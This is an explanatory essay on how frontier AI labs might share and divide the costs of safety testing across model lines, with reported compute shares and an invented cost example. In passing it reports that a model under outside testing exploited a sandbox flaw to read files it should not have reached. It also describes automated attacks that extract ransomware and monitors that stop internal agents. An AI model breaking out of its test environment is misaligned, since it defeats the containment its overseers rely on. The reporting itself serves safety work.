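# Safety evaluation as a joint cost across frontier AI models

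## What do several AI models share when they are tested for safety?

Safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do serious harm or help someone else do it. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, test them for hacking skill, knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, willingness to go along with abusive requests, and signs that they deceive the people who supervise them. A lab usually sells several models at once, in different sizes and at different prices, and uses many of the same tests, testers and monitoring tools on all of them.

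Economists and accountants know the problem of dividing a shared cost from other industries. When a railway lays one track for passengers and freight, for example, someone has to decide how much of the track each should pay for. Cost-allocation theory grew up around such cases and offers formulas for dividing the cost, along with conditions that a reasonable division should meet. The division can matter for safety too, since a team that has to pay for testing out of its own budget may ask for less of it. Using the formulas first requires a list of what the models actually have in common.

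### Model lines

A model line is a family or size tier of models that a lab develops and sells alongside others. Anthropic's Claude models include a small line called Haiku, a mid-sized one called Sonnet and a large one called Opus. Fable and Mythos, at the top of the range, are a single model sold with two levels of safeguards. Each line gets new versions, so Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are two models in one line.

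The lines differ greatly in price. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Anthropic's developer page *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices starting at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The top model costs eighty times as much, at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Customers buy the models for different work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends the small model for summaries, database queries and live customer support, and as a helper to Opus or Sonnet on coding jobs. OpenAI also has a small model, GPT-6 Luna, which costs exactly the same as Haiku for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, according to software developer Simon Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

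### What evaluation infrastructure consists of

Evaluation infrastructure means the test suites, red teams, graders, secure test environments and monitoring systems that a lab uses to find and limit a model's dangers. A system card, the long report that a lab publishes with a new model, is a good place to see all of it together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has more than two hundred pages.

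A test suite is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. One of Anthropic's suites consists of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Another, which it developed with Mozilla, starts from 50 categories of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser. The model gets five tries per category to turn one of these crashes into a working attack. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, its predecessor Mythos 5 in 221 and Opus 5 in 131. The results are comparable only because all three models faced the same tasks.

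Red teams are people, and increasingly programs, that deliberately attack a model. Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it over 6,500 requests to try to bypass its safeguards against hacking. For biology, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, to see whether such pairs could match the world's leading experts.

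The results then go to graders. Some are simple programs that check whether an attack reached its target, and others are language models. Anthropic also has an older model, Opus 4.6, play the user in long conversations. The more dangerous tests run in sandboxes, closed-off computer environments where a model can attack things without affecting real systems. Sandboxes are hard to get right. During outside testing of the new model, a partner saw it exploit a flaw in one and read files it should not have been able to reach.

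Monitoring continues after release. The safeguards on Fable 5.1 include a probe, a small detector attached to the model's internal activity, which screens all traffic for anything related to hacking. A separate language model then checks whatever the probe flags, and the system blocks or allows the conversation based on both results.

### Building, running and monitoring

A lab pays once to build a safety test, pays again each time it runs the test on a model, and pays for monitoring in proportion to how much people use the model.

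Rewind-attacker, Anthropic's automated test of its safeguards against hacking, makes it easy to separate the cost of building a test from the cost of running it. A language model with no safeguards of its own plays the attacker. It gets 400 calls to extract something harmful, such as working ransomware, from a protected model, and it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation when an approach fails. For the September card, Anthropic improved the sandbox, removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, and installed a newer model as one of the graders. It then ran the revised test eight times on each of four models: Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The revisions would presumably have cost about the same for one model as for four, whereas running the test on only one model would have cost less.

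Anthropic does not give a price for the overhaul, and labs do not publish accounts that would reveal it. There is some evidence on the price of ingredients. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, one based on serious software flaws that nobody has made public. Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws on the market, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One of the suites in Anthropic's card uses 41 known flaws. A suite of that size made from unpublished ones would cost roughly $2m to $4m before anyone had written a line of test code. (One frontier lab told Canal that its model could simply find new flaws by itself. If so, the purchase would be unnecessary.)

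Labs also have to build tests more than once, because tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic has retired one hacking benchmark because models had come close to the maximum score. It intends to drop a test about evading DNA screening because it doubts that the scores mean much, and it has replaced its suite on covert influence campaigns with sixteen new scenarios. It is more realistic to treat building as a yearly cost of keeping a usable set of tests than as a one-time cost.

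Public figures are better for the cost of running tests, though they mostly cover tests of ability rather than danger. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collects them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. One complete run of GAIA, one of those benchmarks, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model, the software around it and the number of tokens allowed. A single run is also weak evidence, because agents often fail a task that they passed a moment earlier. Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. Testing unfinished versions of a model multiplies a lab's costs further, and Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots of a model during training.

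A lab has some choice about which of these two layers to put resources into, because more computing when a benchmark is built can reduce the computing needed for each run. The same article describes NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that design neural networks. Its makers used over 100 years of processor time to train networks in advance and tabulate the results. Researchers can look up those results instead of using between one and more than a hundred hours of computing each time they compare two methods.

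Monitoring also has a building cost, since someone has to collect examples and train the detectors. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its models' test results, that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 use the same automated filters against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, so that cost was not repeated for each line. The operating cost, however, rises with use, because a probe that screens all traffic does more work when there is more traffic, and the second language model does more work when the probe flags more. A cheap line with very many users could therefore cost more to monitor than an expensive line, even if it cost much less to test.

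### Shared, joint, incremental and sunk costs

A shared cost is any cost that a lab incurs once for several model lines. One test in the Transparency Hub consists of 61 harmful requests to a coding agent and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, each repeated ten times. Anthropic reports refusal rates on the harmful requests for Haiku 5.5 (84.3%), Sonnet 5.5 (85.2%), Opus 5.5 (81.0%) and Mythos 5.1 (88.5%). Writing the 122 requests was a shared cost, while putting each model through 1,220 sessions counts here as run cost, the cost of applying existing infrastructure to one particular model. Internal monitoring and sandboxes are also shared, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers them and the risks of all the company's models in one document.

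Accountants define a joint cost as the cost of a process that unavoidably yields several products together. A farmer who raises sheep for wool, for example, also gets mutton. Economists often use the term more loosely for any shared cost, which is harmless unless someone applies a conclusion about products like wool and mutton to software tests.

Most evaluation infrastructure is shared but not joint, because a lab that owns a test can choose which models to run it on. For models that do not push the frontier, Anthropic's policy lets it skip the most laborious studies, including uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It tested Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities with automated tests only, without human experts or participants. For Sonnet 5.5, it relied partly on inference. Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher risk thresholds for weapons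 and autonomy, and Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not reached them either. Anthropic can also run a full comparison when it wants one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable and Mythos card, compares the new model with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on Anthropic's internal hacking tests.

Products that are the same model underneath are an exception, or nearly one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Any measurement of what those weights can do applies to both products, so Anthropic could not pay to measure one alone. OpenAI is in a similar position with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power spent on each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats results for GPT-5.5 as a strong guide to Pro, which the company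 tests separately only where the extra computing might change the risk. Even here the cost is not entirely joint, because Fable has safeguards that Mythos lacks, and the 74 hours of attacks by Trajectory Labs tested those safeguards.

Because a lab can leave a model out, each line or group of lines has an incremental cost, which is the amount the lab would save by dropping it. If Anthropic had never made Haiku 5.5, it would still have needed the coding-agent test for its other models, and would have saved only the 1,220 sessions on that test. But if only the most capable model needs a test, the lab would have no reason to build the test without that model.

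How much a lab saves by testing one model fewer depends on when it decides, because some costs are sunk, meaning the money is already spent and can't be recovered. For example, a lab might need a $100,000 software flaw to test only one of its models. If it drops that model before buying the flaw, it saves the $100,000 and the cost of the test runs. If it drops the model after the purchase, it saves only the cost of the runs and any upkeep the test still requires.

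### An invented example

Labs don't publish a complete set of figures for safety testing costs, so this example uses made-up ones to show how rules for dividing those costs behave. An imaginary lab sells three lines of models, Small, Mid and Large. All three need the same basic suite of safety tests. Mid and Large also share an extra layer of tests for models that act as agents, and only Large needs specialist tests for dangerous capabilities. The costs are yearly, and none are sunk because the lab can still decide whether to incur each one.

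| Yearly cost | Total | Small | Mid | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic suite | $10m | needs it | needs it | needs it |
| Agent-testing layer | $10m | – | needs it | needs it |
| Specialist tests for dangerous capabilities | $30m | – | – | needs it |
| Run costs | $20m | $2m | $6m | $12m |

The infrastructure costs $50m and the whole programme costs $70m. Only the first $20m of the infrastructure is a shared cost, because the specialist tests serve a single line. Each line's run cost includes live monitoring, so monitoring has no separate row.

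Mid requires everything that Small requires, and Large requires everything that Mid requires. This keeps the arithmetic short and roughly fits the practice of reserving the most laborious studies for the most capable models. Real model lines are less tidy, since Anthropic sells its small model, Haiku 5.5, for browser use and ran agent tests and some automated biology tests on it. Small is therefore better pictured as a model that only answers questions. The amounts are not estimates of what any lab spends.

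## What do labs report spending on safety, and how do they count it?

Few real figures exist for safety spending, and none corresponds to the testing bill in the invented example. Some measure computing power, others money or publications, and they cover different periods and use different definitions of safety work. Anthropic's figures are a good place to start because the company had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public.

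### Anthropic's accounts

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as companies must before listing their shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated purpose. That purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", does not specify which costs count as safety costs.

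Compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that AI runs on, is Anthropic's largest operating expense. It cost $5.6bn in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6bn, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic wants to improve its ratio of revenue to compute spending, which was a little over two to one. The ratio includes all compute, whether it is used to serve paying customers or to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

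Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, fungible pool", a phrase that economist Li Gan quotes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper on who should pay for safety compute. Fungible means that the same chips can serve customers one day and run experiments the next. Anthropic divides them among research, model development, serving customers and internal use. Safety is not one of those four uses. A test of a new model could reasonably go under research, development or internal use, while screening customers' requests could go under serving customers. Pooling keeps expensive chips busy, but it also leaves no separate set of safety chips whose costs someone could total.

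Gan calculates from the financial statements that at least 62% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than serving paying customers. That includes research and model development, but also free users and the company's own use of its models. The figures are therefore compatible with almost any level of safety spending, from very little to more than half. They also don't show that research grew between the two periods, because both are minimums.

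The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates Gan also cites, puts research and development at about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. This is consistent with Gan's 62% minimum, since Gan's category is wider. But Epoch's figure also covers research as a whole and doesn't separate out any safety work it includes.

Anthropic also wrote the filing for investors, who may see safety mainly as an expense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company addressing regulators or worried citizens has the opposite incentive and might count as much of its spending as it plausibly can as safety spending.

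### Six percent of research compute, for one week

A month before the filing, Anthropic had given a direct figure, estimating that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to follow where compute goes, as well as how much AI research AI itself carries out and how well people oversee AI agents.

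The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of all compute must be smaller. If research took 60% of the total, as Epoch estimated for 2025, safety took 3.6%, which would be about $200m of the second quarter's $5.6bn bill. This calculation mixes three different periods and assumes a constant price for chip time, so the true amount could easily be half or double that. The 6% also covers safety research of every kind, which would include work on new training methods and on how models function internally. It does not show how much went to the test suites and red teams whose cost the model lines share.

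Safety's share of research chips in a single week depends on what the lab is doing that week. If a large training run occupies most of the chips, the share falls, even if the safety teams do the same work as the week before. If the lab is testing a model for release, the share probably rises. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if AI companies coordinate to slow development, and it plans to bring in outside evaluators to follow such measures over time.

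Anthropic also warned that the share of compute does not directly show total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). This matters a lot for testing. Anthropic paid for biologists' time in its crop-disease exercise, but their work would have used very little compute. A lab could spend millions of dollars on such experts, or on unpublished software flaws for a hacking test, without any visible effect on its compute figures.

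Some safety-related work uses a lot of computing, but it isn't obvious which spending category it belongs in. Anthropic has an automatic system that checks what its internal AI agents are about to do and can stop them. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 the agents made over a billion decisions and the system blocked about 0.002% of them. Other monitors check finished work and flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review the 50 or so most urgent. A lab could count the cost of all this checking as safety, computer security, or the ordinary cost of using agents, without changing how the agents are supervised.

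### OpenAI's pledge and the outside estimates

The best-known figure for safety compute comes from a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023. It said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A new Superalignment team was to lead the work. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share.

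Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, 20% would have been a misleading guide to its later spending. The pledge covered a share of the compute the company had secured by one date, and AI companies' compute has grown very quickly. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, promises 20,000 of them to safety and then doubles its total every year. After four years it has 1.6 million chips, and the promised 20,000 are 1.25% of the total. The wording also left open whether safety work would get an equal amount each year or most of it at the end.

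OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that OpenAI planned to devote three times as much of its compute to safety. OpenAI's figure was a share of a fixed stock of compute, for one long-term research problem. Anthropic's is a share of one week's research compute and covers safety work in general. Testing a small model for abusive answers could count toward Anthropic's 6%, but would have done little to fulfil OpenAI's promise, which was about superintelligence.

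Outside estimates cover more companies, but most only distinguish research from serving customers. Epoch AI put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, as Gan notes. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how it estimates the compute that five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use for research and for inference (running finished models).

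Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they accounted for 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the money went to work such as testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic training data and training models that were never released. Denain and Wu have no separate category for safety, and safety experiments would be hard for outsiders to identify because they can look like any other small experiment.

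How large a lab's safety spending looks depends heavily on what the lab compares it with. OpenAI spent about $5bn on research compute in 2024, including roughly $480m on final training runs. A lab with the same budget that put 6% of it into safety would spend $300m. It could truthfully report this as 6% of its research compute spending, or as over 60 cents for every dollar it spends on final training runs.

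Denain and Wu also point out that a dollar does not always buy the same amount of computation. Research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final training run, because chips sit idle between experiments, and jobs fail and need debugging. If safety research follows the same pattern, its share of a lab's spending will be higher than its share of the lab's computation. Gan's percentages are based on dollars, so they could differ from percentages based on computation even if both covered the same work.

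### Counting publications

Outsiders can count publications more easily than chips. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. Finke used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to see how the share of safety work changed over time.

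The share of Anthropic's posts about safety fell clearly, while OpenAI's share rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke was surprised because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three, and suggested that this reputation mostly dated from around 2023. But the 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

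The Anthropic result has a more basic problem. A commenter pointed out that many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not included. As that site took over more of the safety posts, the share of safety posts on the main site could have fallen without any change in the research. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. Finke had also offered another innocent explanation, that the teams building products such as Claude Code had started to publish more.

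The comparison between companies is even less reliable. Google DeepMind's index lists scientific papers, whereas the other two sources are company blogs, which have different requirements for publication. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science research that has little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share. Labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, as another commenter noted, but they are often willing to publish safety work. Safety could therefore make up a much larger share of a lab's publications than of its research.

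This method also counts every item equally, whether it took one person a week or a large team a year. Anthropic's long September system card would have counted as one publication at most. The method is particularly bad at measuring evaluation infrastructure, because a test suite that a lab uses on ten models may never get its own paper. Finke acknowledged this kind of weakness, describing the count as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to the real question.

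### How one item changes the share

Any percentage for safety depends on what counts as safety, and fairly small decisions about what to count can change it a lot. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish regular reports on how they use compute. They illustrate the proposal with a hypothetical lab, whose numbers are useful for testing how much these decisions matter. Out of every 100 units of compute, the lab uses 19 to serve customers, 2 for customer conversations that it also uses for training, 64 for capabilities research, 4 for other research, and 4 for classifiers that monitor for misuse. The remaining 7 are idle.

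If the 4 units of other research are all safety work, safety takes 4 of 68 units of research, or 5.9%. The lab is imaginary, but this share is very close to Anthropic's real estimate. The classifiers are not research, but most people would probably agree that a system for stopping misuse is related to safety. Adding their 4 units to both the safety total and the overall total gives 8 of 72, or 11.1%.

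Training a model to refuse harmful requests is harder to classify. It usually happens late in a model's development, alongside training that makes the model more helpful, and Denain and Wu include this late stage in the cost of final training runs. Suppose that 1 of the lab's 64 units of capabilities research went to teaching the model to refuse. Counting that unit as safety raises safety's share of research from 5.9% to 7.4%. The total stays at 68 units because the work was already counted as research. An auditor could also lower the share by deciding that half of the 4 safety units made the models more capable and should count as capabilities research.

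| What the lab counts as safety | What it divides by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research outside capabilities | All compute | 4 of 100 (4.0%) |
| Research outside capabilities | All research | 4 of 68 (5.9%) |
| Half of that research, after the audit | All research | 2 of 68 (2.9%) |
| Research outside capabilities, and training against misuse | All research | 5 of 68 (7.4%) |
| Research outside capabilities, and misuse classifiers | All research and the classifiers | 8 of 72 (11.1%) |
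| All three of these items | All research and the classifiers | 9 of 72 (12.5%) |

The lab does the same work in every row, yet the highest share is more than four times the lowest. A gap this large could easily hide a real difference between two companies, or suggest one that doesn't exist.

Changing only the denominator can mislead too. In Gan's scenario for modeling who should pay for safety, a lab gives 5% of its compute to safety research and 50% to capability research. Safety's share is therefore 5% of all compute but 9% of research compute, so it can look lower or higher than Anthropic's 6% depending on the denominator. The denominator also matters for targets. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Budgets include salaries and payments to contractors, so a lab could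 be closer to that target than its compute figures suggest.

### Rules for doubtful cases

Work that makes a model both safer and more capable is the hardest to classify. Dean and Larsen would count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification, but they also lean toward counting doubtful work as capabilities work. They would ignore most activities that need little compute.

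Both pairs of authors want to make it possible to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models. Such a limit would give companies a reason to relabel capabilities work as safety, and a strict rule makes that harder. Dean and Larsen count misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most, and they note that it could happen without anyone deliberately lying. But the same strict rule underestimates how much safety work a lab does, because it leaves out safety work with useful side effects. A rule that excludes activities with small compute needs would also leave out most tests with human experts.

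The strict rule can also overstate safety spending, because research outside capabilities isn't necessarily about safety. Westover and Sheffield allow that this category may include some narrow product development. In Dean and Larsen's example, some of the 4 units might go to a better billing tool.

Outside checks would at least force a company to apply its own definition consistently. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that auditors verify regular reports, which could separate AI research, safety research and service to customers. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks that describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research, so that readers can judge the labels. They believe extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. If they mean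 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4 units that their example lab spends on research outside capabilities. Auditors could then detect a large hidden training run, but they might not be able to tell whether a lab had doubled its safety research.

The records behind these reports would be more useful than the percentages for dividing the cost of testing among model lines. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every computing job with its hours and chip type. Entries for jobs that run a model would also name the model, and entries for monitoring jobs would identify the work being monitored. A lab could use these entries to find the compute portion of what it spends running tests on each line, such as Haiku 5.5's sessions on Anthropic's coding-agent test. Entries for research jobs would list an owner, code and data, but would not have to list a model. Building a test for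 several lines would probably be logged as a research job, so the log could show how much compute the work used but not how much of it belongs to Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

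## When is one shared testing programme cheaper than several?

Sharing saves money when several model lines need the same expensive things and a lab can provide them once for all the lines. The invented lab pays $70m a year to test its three lines together. To calculate how much sharing saves, we need to know what Small, Mid and Large would each cost to test in a separate programme that used nothing from the others.

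### Measuring the saving

The economists John Panzar and Robert Willig studied this kind of saving in the 1970s and early 1980s and called it economies of scope. It exists when one organisation can serve several product lines for less than separate organisations would spend on one line each. (Economies of scale, the more familiar idea, concern a single product that gets cheaper per unit as a company makes more of it.)

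Panzar and Willig traced the saving to what they called sharable inputs, which a company buys for one product and can then use for others. An electricity company that builds a power station to meet demand during the day can also run it at night. A safety test is an unusually sharable input, because using it on Opus does not leave less of it for Haiku.

The usual measure compares the saving with the cost of the shared programme:

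degree of economies of scope = (sum of stand-alone costs − cost of serving all lines together) ÷ cost of serving all lines together

A line's stand-alone cost is what it would pay if it had to build everything it needs by itself. For the invented lab, the figures are:

| Yearly cost | Small alone | Mid alone | Large alone | Sum of the three | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic suite | $10m | $10m | $10m | $30m | $10m |
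| Agent-testing layer | – | $10m | $10m | $20m | $10m |
| Specialist tests | – | – | $30m | $30m | $30m |
| Run costs | $2m | $6m | $12m | $20m | $20m |
| Total | $12m | $26m | $62m | $100m | $70m |

Three separate programmes would cost $100m in total, and the shared one would cost $70m. The degree of economies of scope is therefore (100 − 70) / 70, or about 0.43, which means the separate programmes would cost about 43% more than the shared one. The $30m saving is 30% of the separate programmes' total cost, a figure that is easily confused with the 43%.

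If n lines need something that costs F to build, building it once instead of n times saves (n − 1) × F. Sharing therefore saves $20m on the basic suite, which three lines need, and $10m on the agent-testing layer, which two need. The specialist tests are the lab's biggest expense, but they add nothing to the saving because only Large uses them. A lab with only Small and Large would share just the basic suite, and the measure would drop to 10/64, or 0.16. Deciding which lines should benefit from the total saving of $30m requires a separate allocation rule, such as the Shapley split.

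The lab never runs the separate programmes, so their stand-alone costs are hypothetical and the measure is less reliable than it looks. If the lab could buy a good enough test suite for Small from an outside firm for $4m instead of building one, Small's stand-alone cost would fall from $12m to $6m, and the measure would fall to 24/70, or 0.34. Stand-alone cost is even harder to define for a small model that its developer trained with the help of a larger one, because the small model might not exist without the larger one.

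The example also leaves out the cost of sharing. Model teams have to agree on common formats and wait for a central team to fit them in, and they may run tests designed for another model. If this cost more than $30m a year, the measure would be negative and three separate programmes would be cheaper for the lab.

### What a lab can reuse

The design of a test is the easiest part to reuse. PaperBench, for example, asks an AI agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and has 8,316 separate grading criteria. Each new model can be graded on the same criteria but needs its own runs. For OpenAI's older model o1, runs on the 20 papers cost about $8,000, plus $1,320 for grading, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

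Graders are reusable too, and a good one can lower the cost of every later run. The $1,320 is the price with a small model, o3-mini, as the grader. With o1, it would be about $16,600. If a lab checked once that o3-mini was accurate enough, it could save about $15,000 on each model it tested.

Human experts' results can be among the most valuable test data to reuse. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, consists of seven research-engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours each. METR collected 71 attempts by human experts for comparison with models, which could have taken up to 568 hours of skilled work. Running one model through all seven tasks once costs between $140 and $840. The experts' results stay useful for the next model, as long as the tasks and time limits don't change.

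Secure test environments work much the same way, apart from repairs. Expert staff are only partly a shared cost. A biologist who has learned to judge a model's answers can apply that knowledge to every line, so the lab pays for the learning once. But an hour the biologist spends attacking Opus can't be spent on Sonnet. Human red-teaming is therefore still mostly a run cost, even when the same people do it for every model.

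Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, is also largely a run cost. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tries to approximate the most that a determined attacker could get from a model. It uses the most powerful settings and the best available scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. It also tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and it may have to make that version specially. A lab can reuse the method and often the scaffold, but it can't use last year's non-refusing version to measure this year's model.

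OpenAI limits the most expensive repeated work by using two kinds of tests. It runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model that its framework covers. It reserves deep dives, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, for cases where an internal advisory group wants more evidence. This makes the shared part of the programme larger relative to the part that recurs.

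### Do rising run costs shrink the saving?

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a small shared programme that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks. The tasks included coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and HAL used standard testing software and a single cost-tracking system. An attempt cost $1.84 on average, and testing a model cost about $4,400.

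Individual results vary widely around these averages. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so we can't tell which caused the difference. A lab could easily waste money by reusing one scaffold for every line when it suits only some.

Labs could try to offset higher run costs by using fewer tasks. This works very well for static tests, where a model answers a question and stops. Stanford's HELM benchmark cost roughly $100,000 for 30 models, and researchers later found that 0.5% to 1% of the computing would have ranked the models in almost the same order. Another group cut a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. For tests of agents, the best comparable method cuts costs only to between about 29% and 50% of the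 full cost, because each task is a long series of actions whose outcome varies between attempts.

That method keeps the tasks that earlier models solved between 30% and 70% of the time. A lab needs results from several models to identify these tasks, so the method depends on sharing. It is also poorly suited to safety testing because it drops tasks that no earlier model could solve. Those tasks are useless for ranking the earlier models, but they may be the ones that would reveal a dangerous new ability in the next model.

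Run costs are likely to grow because tests may need to let agents use more tokens. Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, varied this limit and found that low limits can make models look less capable than they are. In AISI's collection of hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. With fewer than 30 million, no model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

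Newer models gained more from a higher token limit than older ones. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it had the same chance on tasks that take about four hours. Extra tokens didn't help on a healthcare benchmark, where every model levelled off within its usual limit, and AISI expects the gains to be largest where an agent can check its own work. But a lab can't safely reuse an older model's limit for a newer one, so finding a high enough limit is another recurring cost.

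This cost varies widely between models because their token prices differ. At the $8 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for its top model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the cost of an attempt from $20 to $400. For Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million, the cost rises from $0.25 to $5. One attempt at each of 78 hacking tasks, the number in one of AISI's comparisons, would cost up to $31,200 for the large model and $390 for the small one. These estimates are rough because output tokens cost more and a lab doesn't pay its own list prices.

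In the invented example, higher run costs reduce the measure of economies of scope without reducing the amount that the lab saves:

| Run costs | Three programmes | One programme | Saving | Degree of economies of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $100m | $70m | $30m | 0.43 |
| $100m | $180m | $150m | $30m | 0.20 |
| $400m | $480m | $450m | $30m | 0.07 |

The last row multiplies run costs by twenty, the same factor by which AISI's higher limit multiplies tokens. This overstates the effect because the example's run costs include live monitoring, which wouldn't cost more just because the tests did. Still, a lab with run costs on this scale should care more about which tests it runs on which models than about the cost of building the tests.

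The table also keeps building costs fixed, which may be unrealistic. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Longer tasks also make human comparisons more expensive, because experts have to spend longer on them. If a lab replaces one-hour tests with twenty-hour ones, both building and run costs could rise, and the measure might hardly change.

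Falling prices also help. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance on a benchmark was falling 9-fold to 900-fold per year. Repeating an old test should therefore soon become cheap enough to do for every line. Finding out what the newest models can do remains expensive. In May 2025, before AISI tried budgets of 50 million tokens or more, Cottier put the cost of thorough testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

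### Relying on an earlier model's tests

A lab may also be able to reuse results from one thoroughly tested model for the next, if the next is no more dangerous, instead of repeating the runs. In the example, suppose results from Large let the lab skip $2m of Mid's runs. The shared programme then costs $68m. Mid's stand-alone cost is still $26m, because a separate programme would not have Large's results, so the measure rises to 32/68, or 0.47.

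*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet the safety duties that EU law places on developers of the most capable models. A company that follows the code can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model only if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores no more than negligibly higher on a set of light-weight benchmarks, and the company knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk.

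A developer whose model qualifies can skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For a lab with several model lines, the exemption from external evaluation is probably worth more than the exemption from publishing, because the lab would otherwise have to pay human testers repeatedly.

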